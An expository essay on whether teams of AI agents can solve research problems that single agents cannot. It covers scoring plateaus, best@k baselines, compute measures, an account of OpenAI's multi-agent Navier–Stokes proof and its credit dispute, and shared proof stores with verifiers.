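# Can Teams of AI Agents Solve Open Research Problems That Single Agents Cannot?

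## What a plateau is and how a team can be compared with one agent

A language model is a program that continues text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model receives the output as more text. The loop repeats until the agent finishes its task or uses up its budget. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists web browsers, Linux terminals and Python interpreters as tools. A team is several agents that work on one problem and can see some of each other's results while they work. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of two to five agents. It also mentions a much larger group of roughly 10,000 agents, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to obtain a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid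 flow.

Researchers build such teams hoping to solve problems that a single agent gets stuck on. It is hard to tell whether the teams succeed, because a team of ten usually uses ten times as much compute as one agent and makes ten attempts instead of one.

Nearly every comparison of this kind needs a verifier, which is anything that can tell a better answer from a worse one, such as a scoring program, a proof checker or a referee. An early experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much the verifier matters. A model wrote 100 programs for each of 164 programming exercises. With one program per exercise, the model solved 37.7% of them. Using automatic tests to choose from the 100 raised the figure to 77.5%, while choosing the program the model rated most probable raised it to only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the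 other 99 attempts depended on the tests.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of output tokens, the ones a model generates, is a rough measure of how much work an agent has done.

### Two meanings of "plateau"

The phrase "knowledge plateau" can mean two things. In the plainer sense, an agent's scores stop rising even with more time or tokens. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, gains came early in a run and typically levelled off after about nine hours. The timing depends on the model. *AREX-2* (2026) gave agents five hours on each of 188 programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours and DeepSeek-V4-Flash after three, while the paper's namesake agent was still improving slowly at the end.

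Skilled people can keep improving for much longer than agents. In *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two agent systems on a two-week programming contest from 2022. The systems ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. The agents' scores rose quickly for a few hours but had stopped rising by 24 hours, after as many as 100 million tokens in a single trial. The best human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for the full two weeks.

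In the other sense of the phrase, the agent goes on working but keeps returning to approaches it already has. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tried to make this visible in *Fork-and-Flush*. They ran an agent eight times on one optimisation task, with the same model and starting point each time. They then asked a language model which of the resulting programs took similar approaches, and drew a map that placed similar programs close together. Each run stayed mostly within one region of the map, which they call an "idea basin". Final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and some runs apparently spent most of their budget refining a worse idea. The map depends on how well a language model judges similarity, though across five tasks such maps correctly predicted 85% of held-back judgements, where chance would give 50%.

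Flat scores and stale ideas often go together, but scores can also flatten because agents quit early or because experimenters limit the runs. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks and found that 66% ended because the agent stopped, typically with about two thirds of its time unused. These early endings accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the average score curve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can look like a plateau. When they raised the allowance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from the usual one million tokens to ten million, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points. That average comes from only twelve problems, and the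 gains varied a lot between models, but newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets than older ones did.

These objections do not apply to every plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced agents to keep working until the budget ran out, and accuracy still levelled off or fell beyond a point that differed by model and subject.

### Why agents get stuck

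Part of the explanation is that an agent settles on an approach early, when it knows least about the problem. Every later step then starts from the files and reasoning that approach produced.

Limited context makes the commitment harder to undo. An agent's context is the text its model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, its past reasoning and the results of past commands. As the context fills up, the agent loses track of what it has tried. After nine hours in *ResearchGym*, for example, a disproportionate share of the computation went to retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. A long history can also lead an agent to repeat an old decision. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that restarts a stopped agent from the same conversation in which it decided to stop, so the agent largely repeats that decision.

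To test the role of context, Cai and colleagues wiped the agent's conversation at intervals but kept its files. The average score over eleven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.55. So the old conversation had held the agent back, but other things did too. In one run on a packing puzzle, four copies of the agent started with empty conversations and the same files. One jumped to a new region of the map, while the other three hardly moved.

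Starting again from nothing, with fresh agents, gets rid of both the old files and the old conversation. It does not get rid of the model. All the agents are then repeated samples from the same source, and their ideas overlap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, put numbers on the diminishing returns. Suppose the scores of independent agents follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N agents is then

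μ + σ · a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten agents, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200, so going from ten agents to 100 buys less than going from one to ten. Real scores are not exactly normal, but the pattern held: on twelve tasks, 50 agents had already secured between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents brought.

The formula also implies that extra attempts don't help when σ is zero. Cai and colleagues studied this using logic puzzles of adjustable size. Runs differed most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when the puzzle was trivial or hopeless. They expect research problems to fall in the middle of that range. Some surely do, but a famous conjecture could just as well be so hard that every run fails in the same way.

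### What independent attempts can achieve

Independent agents are several agents with the same problem that never see each other's work; the experimenter keeps the best result. The usual name for that result is best@k, where k is the number of agents, and team@k is the result of k agents that communicate. If one agent solves a problem with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent agents all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

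best@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. Experimenters have n trials, of which s succeeded, and it is tempting to put s/n in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased estimate (it comes out too low on average) and used a count instead. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k trials out of n, and C(n − s, k) of them contain no success, which gives

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

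Park and colleagues, who ran 64 single-agent trials on each of their test games, used the same formula. For a game with one success in 64 trials, the ratio C(63, 5) / C(64, 5) simplifies to 59/64, so the estimated chance that at least one of five independent agents succeeds is best@5 = 1 − 59/64 = 5/64, or 7.8%. This is also the probability that five trials drawn at random from the 64 include the successful one. Putting 1/64 into the simpler formula gives 7.6%. The difference is small here and much smaller than the uncertainty, since both figures depend on one successful run and would have been zero if it had failed.

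Many tasks give a score instead of a pass or a fail. For these tasks, best@k is the highest score in a group of k runs, averaged over all possible groups of that size. In an example from Wang and colleagues, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best score is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

If p = 0, then best@k = 0 for every k, and ten thousand independent agents do no better than one. Any success by a team would then have to come from communication. This could happen if the solution can be divided into steps that different members can each reach, because one agent could start from another's partial result.

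However, it is hard to know that p is really zero. If p were 4.6%, an agent would still fail 64 times in a row about one time in twenty, and at least one of five independent agents would solve the problem 21% of the time. So a team of five that solves the problem in a fifth of its trials may be doing no better than five independent agents. If the team succeeds in most of its trials, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

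### Three baselines for a team

A team of k agents can beat a single agent because it uses more total compute, makes more attempts, or has members that communicate. Only communication is unique to teams, so a fair test has to control for total compute and number of attempts.

One baseline gives a single agent k times the budget. This removes the advantage in compute, provided that the agent really uses the extra budget and does not quit early. Another runs k independent agents and keeps the best, so that the team no longer gains from the number of attempts either. The remaining one keeps adding independent agents until their best result matches the team's, which turns the value of communication into a number of agents. If a team succeeds with probability T, the size of the matching pool is

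N = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p)

If p = 1/64 and the team succeeds half the time, N is about 44. If p = 0, no pool is large enough to match the team.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on a machine-learning task shows why a team should be compared with both a longer single run and the best of several independent runs. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. A team of two working for six hours, which also uses twelve agent-hours, averaged 57.4. The whole gain came from having a second attempt, since the better of two independent six-hour agents averaged 57.6. There were only ten teams, and all the six-hour scores come from the halfway point of longer runs. With ten agents on the same task, the team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Of the team's lead of roughly 27 points over one agent, about 17 came from extra attempts and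 about 10 from communication. On four of the study's twelve tasks, communication lowered the score, and the team of ten did worse than the best of ten independent agents.

The stronger baseline for a team is sometimes one long run by a single agent and sometimes several shorter independent runs. Cai and colleagues found that four runs with a quarter of the budget each scored somewhat higher than one long run, 0.54 against 0.47 on their normalised scale. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to control robots, reports the opposite. With equal budgets, one long session beat the best of three short ones by 14.5 to 31.9 points for four of the five models. The fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, gained only 2.9 points from the long session, and it was the only model that usually reached its first success within the length of a short attempt. A researcher who compares a team only with independent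 agents may therefore have stopped each agent just before it would have made progress.

### Measures of cost

"The same budget" can mean the same elapsed time, agent-hours, tokens or money, and the ranking of systems can depend on which measure is used.

Comparing runs by elapsed time favours teams, because ten agents working in parallel for an hour take no longer than one agent does. *Stateless Language Agents* measures runs in cumulative tokens for this reason. Agent-hours also correct for parallel work, but the result depends on whether one counts hours allotted or hours worked. Of the seven models Zheng and colleagues compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh in points gained per unit of time allotted, but first and second per unit of time worked, because they tend to stop early.

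Comparing by cost can reverse the order again, because models differ so much in price. On a task that requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, Wang and colleagues found that one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten agents running the small model Qwen3.8-27B. The single agent is therefore far ahead when the two are compared by agent-hours. But eight of the small-model teams can be run for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the best of the eight teams scored 52.0, while the best of the five agents scored 47.9.

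Output tokens are a better guide to how much thinking a system has done than to what it costs, because agents read far more than they write. An agent sends its growing context through the model again with each request. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics processors, 840 sessions read 16.8 billion tokens and wrote 180 million, a ratio of about 93 to 1, at a list price of $7,128. Most of that reading was of stored text that the model had already seen, which providers sell at a discount. But agents reread so much of this text that it still accounts for most of the cost in *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding agents at work.

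For teams the gap is probably wider. A message that one agent writes once may enter the context of every other member, and each of them must then process it again at every later step. Some of the extra token use does appear in the output count. Park and colleagues gave their communicating and independent agents the same individual limits, and the teams still generated nearly twice as many output tokens. To match output, a team of five should therefore have been compared with nearly ten independent agents.

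## Giving different groups different versions of the problem

Asking copies of the same model different questions can keep them from settling on similar ideas. A formulation is one precise version of a problem. "Prove it" and "disprove it" are two formulations, and the same question with an added assumption is another. An agent told to prove a statement will usually look for a proof even if the statement is false, so a team can hedge by giving each formulation to a separate group.

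OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem in September 2026, in the run of about 10,000 agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of what is public about the team's organisation comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

### The problem and its four official versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

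∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (friction inside the fluid) and f any force from outside. The condition ∇ · u = 0 rules out compression.

The open question was whether viscosity always prevents a fluid that starts out moving smoothly from reaching unlimited speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call such an event a singularity, or blowup. Viscosity works against it by evening out differences in velocity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Solving it requires a proof of any one of the four statements in the official description.

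| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited space | none | every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| B | a box that repeats periodically | none | every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| C | unlimited space | smooth | some starting flow and force lead to breakdown |
| D | a box that repeats periodically | smooth | some starting flow and force lead to breakdown |

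Only C allows a force, so A and C could both be true if a fluid blows up only when something pushes it. At least one of them must be true, because if A is false, some flow blows up without any force, and C holds with the force set to zero. C is therefore an easier target than a refutation of A.

The force also allows a different kind of proof. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026), the paper that came out of the run, starts from the observation that any incompressible flow satisfies the equation if the force is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while this force stays smooth. Someone trying to refute A can't choose the force this way, because it must be exactly zero.

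### How the run went

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could communicate with others in their group. The researchers assigned all the variants of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B, and others received C and D.

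The researchers also set some "easier" problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and, to the researchers' surprise, solved it. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that a smooth flow, at first confined to a bounded region, can blow up with no outside force.

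This led OpenAI to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, move agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. When a further-trained version of the internal model became available, the researchers switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate each group's most useful insights, and wrote follow-up prompts that drew on them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

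The agents could not simply use the Euler theorem as a step in the larger proof, because even a little viscosity changes how a fluid behaves. They could, however, borrow a method from its proof. OpenAI does not say what they borrowed, but both proofs rely on small, localised oscillations that a larger flow amplifies.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, the larger flow is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes more slender. Let τ be the time left before the singularity. The radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height slightly more slowly, like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The volume of the core is of order τ^(3/2 − h), so its kinetic energy, which scales as volume times speed squared, is of order τ^(1/2 − 3h). This goes to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

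In a ring around the core, however, the leftover force also becomes infinite, which version C forbids. The proof cancels the infinite part by adding pulses, small oscillations that draw energy from the shear in the ring and grow until viscosity damps them. The pulses supply the momentum the vortex lacks, leaving only a smooth force, which proves C. The whole flow stays inside a bounded region, so it also fits in a periodic box, which proves D.

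The agents finished the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Euler agents had taken about 50 hours, so the other agents could have worked with the Euler solution for at most about 38. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that OpenAI already sold to the public, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

### Size and cost

Across all the problems, OpenAI counted 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion output tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. The remaining 170 billion tokens went to the Euler result and the attempts on the other problems.

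The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Dividing all the Navier–Stokes work evenly among 10,000 agents gives about 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. These averages are crude, because agents joined partway through and the totals probably include groups that failed, but they suggest that the agents wrote far more for their own work than in messages to one another.

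OpenAI has given only rough figures for the cost of solving the problem. Its executives told reporters it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, puts it at several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read, or too high because it uses a retail price that OpenAI does not pay.

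### What the run shows about teams

In this run, a very large team of agents, directed by people, solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. OpenAI reported no comparison with agents working alone, so it is unclear whether the problem required a team.

The useful comparison would have been thousands of independent agents with the same prompts and the same total budget. A single agent with that budget would have been impractical, because at 100 tokens a second it would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. The smaller Euler run would take much less compute to repeat this way, with 100 agents that cannot communicate and the September version of the model, which had not yet been exposed to the published solution.

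The change of model makes it even harder to tell how much the number of agents and the Euler solution mattered, because the later version might have found the proof with far fewer agents or without that solution. OpenAI has not said how much of the progress came before the switch.

People also made several of the most important decisions. They chose the easier problems, recognised that the Euler result was a reason to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and decided when to pool the groups' ideas. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the proof lists only "OPENAI" as its author. Readers therefore cannot tell where the strategy came from, or what the company's researchers contributed and what the agents did, which seriously limits what they can learn from the run about organising agents.

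The consolidation step is the most interesting evidence that communication helps, because it gave the successful group ideas from earlier work. But OpenAI does not describe a group that worked without such guidance, so there is no comparison to show whether the guidance helped.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted the run was about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Willison's summary, they had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough on August 15, proving blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

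They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, which builds a singularity from an infinite sequence of individually harmless layers. The difficulty, Quanta Magazine explains, was that the combined layers could require a badly behaved force. In a post on the pair's result, Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that each step adds small, fine-scale waves to an existing flow. The flow amplifies these waves until they dominate, just in time for the next step.

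Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable. Once they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they published in a hurry, shortly before midnight on September 7. OpenAI announced its own result about twelve hours later.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted the same approach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A second Scientific American article adds that, in this account, OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and the news led it to focus on forcing, a part of the official problem that researchers often ignore. Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. In the passage that Willison quotes, Buckmaster recalls being told that the model did not look up user data, and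 getting no answer about training. Axios reports a further allegation that Bubeck pushed to keep Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for a competitor.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but says it cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after finishing its proof to offer a simultaneous release and recognise their priority. It accepts that they came first on the Euler equations with a force.

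The two sides also describe the mathematics differently. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly, while Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions are partly right. Both approaches allow a smooth force, and in both a larger flow amplifies small waves. But in the method Tao describes, the waves repeatedly take over the flow as it approaches the singularity, whereas in OpenAI's proof a single vortex reaches infinite speed and the waves keep the force smooth.

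The resemblance alone is weak evidence that private work leaked, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and versions C and D mention the force. However, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa in its discussion of earlier work, although Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story.

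Even if no private work reached the agents, the rumour itself was useful because it suggested that current models could solve problems of this kind. OpenAI spent millions of dollars partly because of it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find it.

### The stronger result of November

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, correctly calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. The new proof implies C and D and also disproves A and B, which OpenAI's proof had left open. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many experts had regarded the force as a loophole in the wording of the problem.

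The route was also different. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes it as one of the paths specialists had expected to work. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper is 79 pages long, and Faisal puts the accompanying Lean proof at roughly 600,000 lines. The Lean proof takes the computed approximation as given. The authors did not release the file containing that approximation when they published, but promised to do so soon. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a more readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force.

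Public descriptions give few details of how the pair organised their agents. Tao mentions "heavy AI usage". Faisal reports that the pair used Claude throughout, and that other accounts mention Codex for the text and the formal code. Neither Tao nor Faisal gives the number of agents or says whether the agents exchanged results, so the November proof cannot be counted as a success for either a team or a single agent.

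About ten weeks after OpenAI's work, two mathematicians and their models went further than OpenAI had. This weakens the case that a problem this hard requires an openly communicating group of 10,000 agents. But the mathematicians may have run a large team without saying so, and they had advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked in September, including OpenAI's published proofs.

### When splitting by formulation helps

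Splitting is most useful when nobody knows whether a statement is true. Suppose a team has two equal halves, and each half would succeed with probability S if it worked on the true version. Suppose also that people think one version is true with probability q, and that its opposite is true otherwise. If the team splits, one half is always on the right side, so the team succeeds with probability S. If both halves work independently on the favoured version, they succeed with probability

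q · (1 − (1 − S)²) = q · S · (2 − S)

Splitting is therefore better when

q < 1 / (2 − S)

For a hard problem with S = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.53, so the team should split only if the two possibilities are almost equally likely. With S = 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. Large teams have more reason to split than small ones, because the second half of a large team adds little once the first half is likely to succeed. The calculation assumes the halves work independently, so if they would help each other by communicating, there is more reason to keep them together.

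For Navier–Stokes, the case for an even split was fairly weak by September 2026. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on Tao's blog about the pair's Euler result, describes blowup with a smooth force as already "widely expected" and blowup without one as possible too. Someone who was 90% confident in blowup should have split the agents evenly only if each half had at least an 89% chance of success. But expert opinion can change. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity. A team that followed the experts then would have assigned all its agents to proving a false statement.

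A team can change its first allocation of agents. OpenAI spread its agents widely and then moved them when the Euler result came in. A temporary early split uses fewer resources than a permanent one, and it can provide evidence about which side is more promising.

Separating formulations can also help when their truth is not in doubt. C and the refutation of A both require a singularity, but they allow different tools. With a force, OpenAI's agents could choose a flow and then repair what was left over. Without one, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computed approximation and proved that a true solution was nearby. A group that treats "find a singularity" as one question may settle on whichever method it tries first. Separate prompts at least ensure that some agents start from each version.

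Giving groups different versions can waste work. Groups assigned A or B could not have proved them, although a failed proof may show where a singularity could form. OpenAI's published totals don't show how many tokens went to those versions. Assigning C and D to separate groups would also have brought little benefit, because once the agents had a singularity in a bounded region, D followed with almost no extra work. Separate groups are worthwhile when the versions need different ideas, and versions that are worded differently may not.

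Separate groups may also prove the same intermediate result. Pooling their insights, as OpenAI did with Codex, reduces this repetition and spares each agent from reading thousands of messages. The timing matters, but OpenAI says only that it waited "some time". Pooling too early may lead every group to adopt the same approach, which removes the benefit of the split, while waiting too long may leave one group stuck for days on a step that another has already solved.

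## Dividing the work and passing results between agents

Most teams of agents divide work and pass on results through a coordinator, a shared store, a market, or a mixture of these. A coordinator is an agent that assigns tasks to the others. A shared store is a collection of results that every agent can search and, under some rules, add to. In a market, agents pick their own tasks and earn rewards for completing them.

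### Coordinators

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics with a coordinator, three to nine workers and a verifier. A mathematician gives the coordinator a problem in ordinary language. The coordinator plans the work and gives each worker one small task, such as proving a lemma (an intermediate result) or looking for a counterexample. Every hour or two, it reads the workers' logs, summarises progress, asks GPT-5.5-pro for strategic advice and assigns new tasks. GPT-5.5-pro was the best at mathematics of the models used, but it cost too much to run continuously.

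*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the coordinator controls the plan but cannot add facts to the proof. A bad hunch from the coordinator or from GPT-5.5-pro can therefore waste the workers' time, but later results can't use it as a premise.

A coordinator can fail by dividing a problem into pieces whose solutions don't together solve the whole. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates existing proofs into Lean and guards against this failure. Before other agents start on the pieces, one agent must prove in Lean that the pieces together imply the original statement. This check is possible only when someone can state every piece formally at the outset. In a search in ordinary language, a gap between the pieces may not show until the end.

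A coordinator also can't pass on an idea that none of its agents has. In one Danus run, on a conjecture in geometry, the coordinator split the problem into five cases. The workers solved the three that experts considered harder, using a method the experts had not expected. They got stuck on the other two until a mathematician suggested a technique that specialists already used for such cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra workers only produce more shallow results when a solution needs an idea beyond what any single model call proposes. If they are right, a coordinator helps most with problems that are too long for one agent, and much less with problems where every agent keeps returning to the same ideas.

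### Shared stores

A shared store keeps agents' contexts short, because each agent looks up only what its current task requires.

The store in Danus is a graph of facts. Each fact is a statement with a proof and links to the earlier facts that the proof uses. When a worker submits a fact, a copy of the verifier with no memory of earlier submissions checks it. If the proof passes, the fact enters the graph and any worker can build on it. Plans, failed attempts and counterexamples go into a separate memory, which workers can read but can't cite as proof. The search ends when the original statement, or its refutation, enters the graph.

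*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this design in a system called Ansatz. Ansatz has a second graph for the search itself, whose links record, for example, that a counterexample refutes a plan or that an obstacle blocks it. An extra agent, the curator, scores the open plans by how promising they look. The curator can't assign work or add facts, so its scores affect only what the workers try next.

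*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) organises its store around the gaps in a proof. A critic lists the gaps and ranks them by severity and by how many later claims depend on each one. A solver then repairs the most important ones. These roles mostly take turns on one proof, so RMA is closer to a single well-organised agent than to a team searching in parallel.

| | Danus | Ansatz | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|
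| What the store holds | facts with proofs and links; separately, plans and failed attempts | the same, plus a graph linking plans, obstacles and counterexamples | proof revisions, unresolved issues, past attempts, notes on the literature |
| Who can add to the proof | workers, once the verifier accepts the submission | workers, once the verifier accepts the submission | a central program that writes back each role's output |
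| How mistakes come out | revoking a fact also removes everything that depends on it | the coordinator revokes a fact, with the same effect | each round checks the whole proof again and lists new issues |

RMA provides the most careful evidence that the form of the store matters. Zhao and colleagues replaced its separate, searchable records with summaries and kept the model, prompts, tools and $100 limit per problem the same. Mathematicians who did not know which version had produced each proof passed 25 of 30 with the full store and 16 of 30 with summaries. The results differed on 17 problems, and in 13 of those only the proof produced with the full store passed.

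A store helps little if agents read too much of it. In another test, where a language model scored the proofs, the full system averaged 8.5, a version that put the whole store into every prompt averaged 3.4, and a version with no lasting store averaged 2.6. Irrelevant text may not explain the entire drop from 8.5 to 3.4, because longer prompts also change how a model uses its budget.

Evidence that parallel workers help is weaker. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this with a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence. Rethlas, an earlier system that amounts to one Danus worker with the same verifier, failed to solve the problem in three attempts. Danus, with seven workers and the same models, solved it in about five days. Liu and colleagues credit the way Danus organises the work. But an agent that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance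 of failing three times in a row, and they do not say that the two systems had equal budgets.

Jiang and colleagues tested Ansatz on First Proof, a series of research-level problems that mathematicians contribute. By the researchers' own criteria, Ansatz passed all ten problems in the second batch, one of them with a partial result. Danus passed seven and Codex passed six. However, language models judged Ansatz's proofs, and it had passed only eight problems before the researchers gave it extra time on the other two. A version with half as many workers and a plain notebook instead of a fact graph also passed eight, so the graph may have contributed little.

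A growing store of accepted facts does not mean the answer is near, either. Ansatz solved a metric geometry problem with 586 accepted facts, but it only partially solved a probability problem for which it accepted 4,102 facts and used 322 million of its 922 million recorded tokens.

Both systems have nevertheless produced new mathematics. Ansatz settled four longstanding open problems with proofs that Lean has checked. One is a conjecture from the 1980s about which trees (networks without loops) have the largest subtrees on average. In about 90 minutes, with five workers and no mathematical hints, Danus proved a conjecture about how fast a certain sequence of numbers grows. GPT-5.5-pro had made no meaningful progress on it when asked directly, but a single query is a much weaker baseline than one agent working for as long as the team did.

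### How a false lemma spreads

A shared store can spread errors as easily as results. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory in general agent workflows, is motivated by the same concern that one agent's record can later determine another agent's answer or action.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberate arithmetic error. Suppose one agent stores the lemma "the product of two odd numbers is even". A second agent uses it to prove that the square of an odd number is even, and a third applies that theorem to positive odd numbers. Only the first agent has made a mistake. A reviewer who asks whether the theorem follows from the lemma will correctly say yes, and the third agent may never read the lemma.

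Reviewing each result before it enters the store can prevent this. A reviewer can reject the lemma just by trying 3 × 5 = 15, and the other agents then never see it. If the reviewer misses the mistake and someone notices it later, revoking the lemma also removes the two results linked to it and leaves the rest of the store alone. However, a result that relies on the lemma will stay in the store if the agent that added it didn't declare the link.

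The reviewer should be separate from the agent that wrote the proof. When Jiang and colleagues let workers review their own submissions, the workers rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier rechecked 206 of the accepted entries and rejected 20, or about 10%. The sample was not random, and some of the rejected statements may be true despite a flawed proof. But after the second review, one of the seven problems that this version of the system seemed to have solved no longer counted as solved.

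Small error rates matter because long proofs rest on many entries. If each entry is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then all n entries behind a theorem are right with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 10% and n = 20, the probability that all the entries are right is only 12%. If a verifier catches 95% of the wrong entries and accepts all the right ones, e falls to about 0.55% and the probability rises to about 90%. But the matroid proof in Danus rests on 664 facts, and at that error rate the probability that all of them are right is only about 3%. A proof that long needs a verifier that catches far more than 95% of the wrong entries. The mathematicians who checked the matroid paper found one lemma without a valid argument, and the lemma turned out to be true, so the real error rate was probably much lower than 0.55%.

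The verifier in both systems runs the same model as the workers, so their errors are not fully independent and it may miss the same mistakes. The verifier in Danus also assumes that published references are correct. In one run, a published paper defined "nilpotent", which has several meanings in mathematics, incorrectly, and the mistake passed into the proof. Human experts noticed it when they read the finished manuscript. Danus then revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the argument, while 687 other facts stayed in the graph.

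### Bounties

In principle, a market can divide work among agents without a coordinator. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) used a market to formalise about 200 pages of a topology textbook, which means rewriting the definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. The mathematics was already known, so the experiment tests how a market divides work, not whether it can find new proofs.

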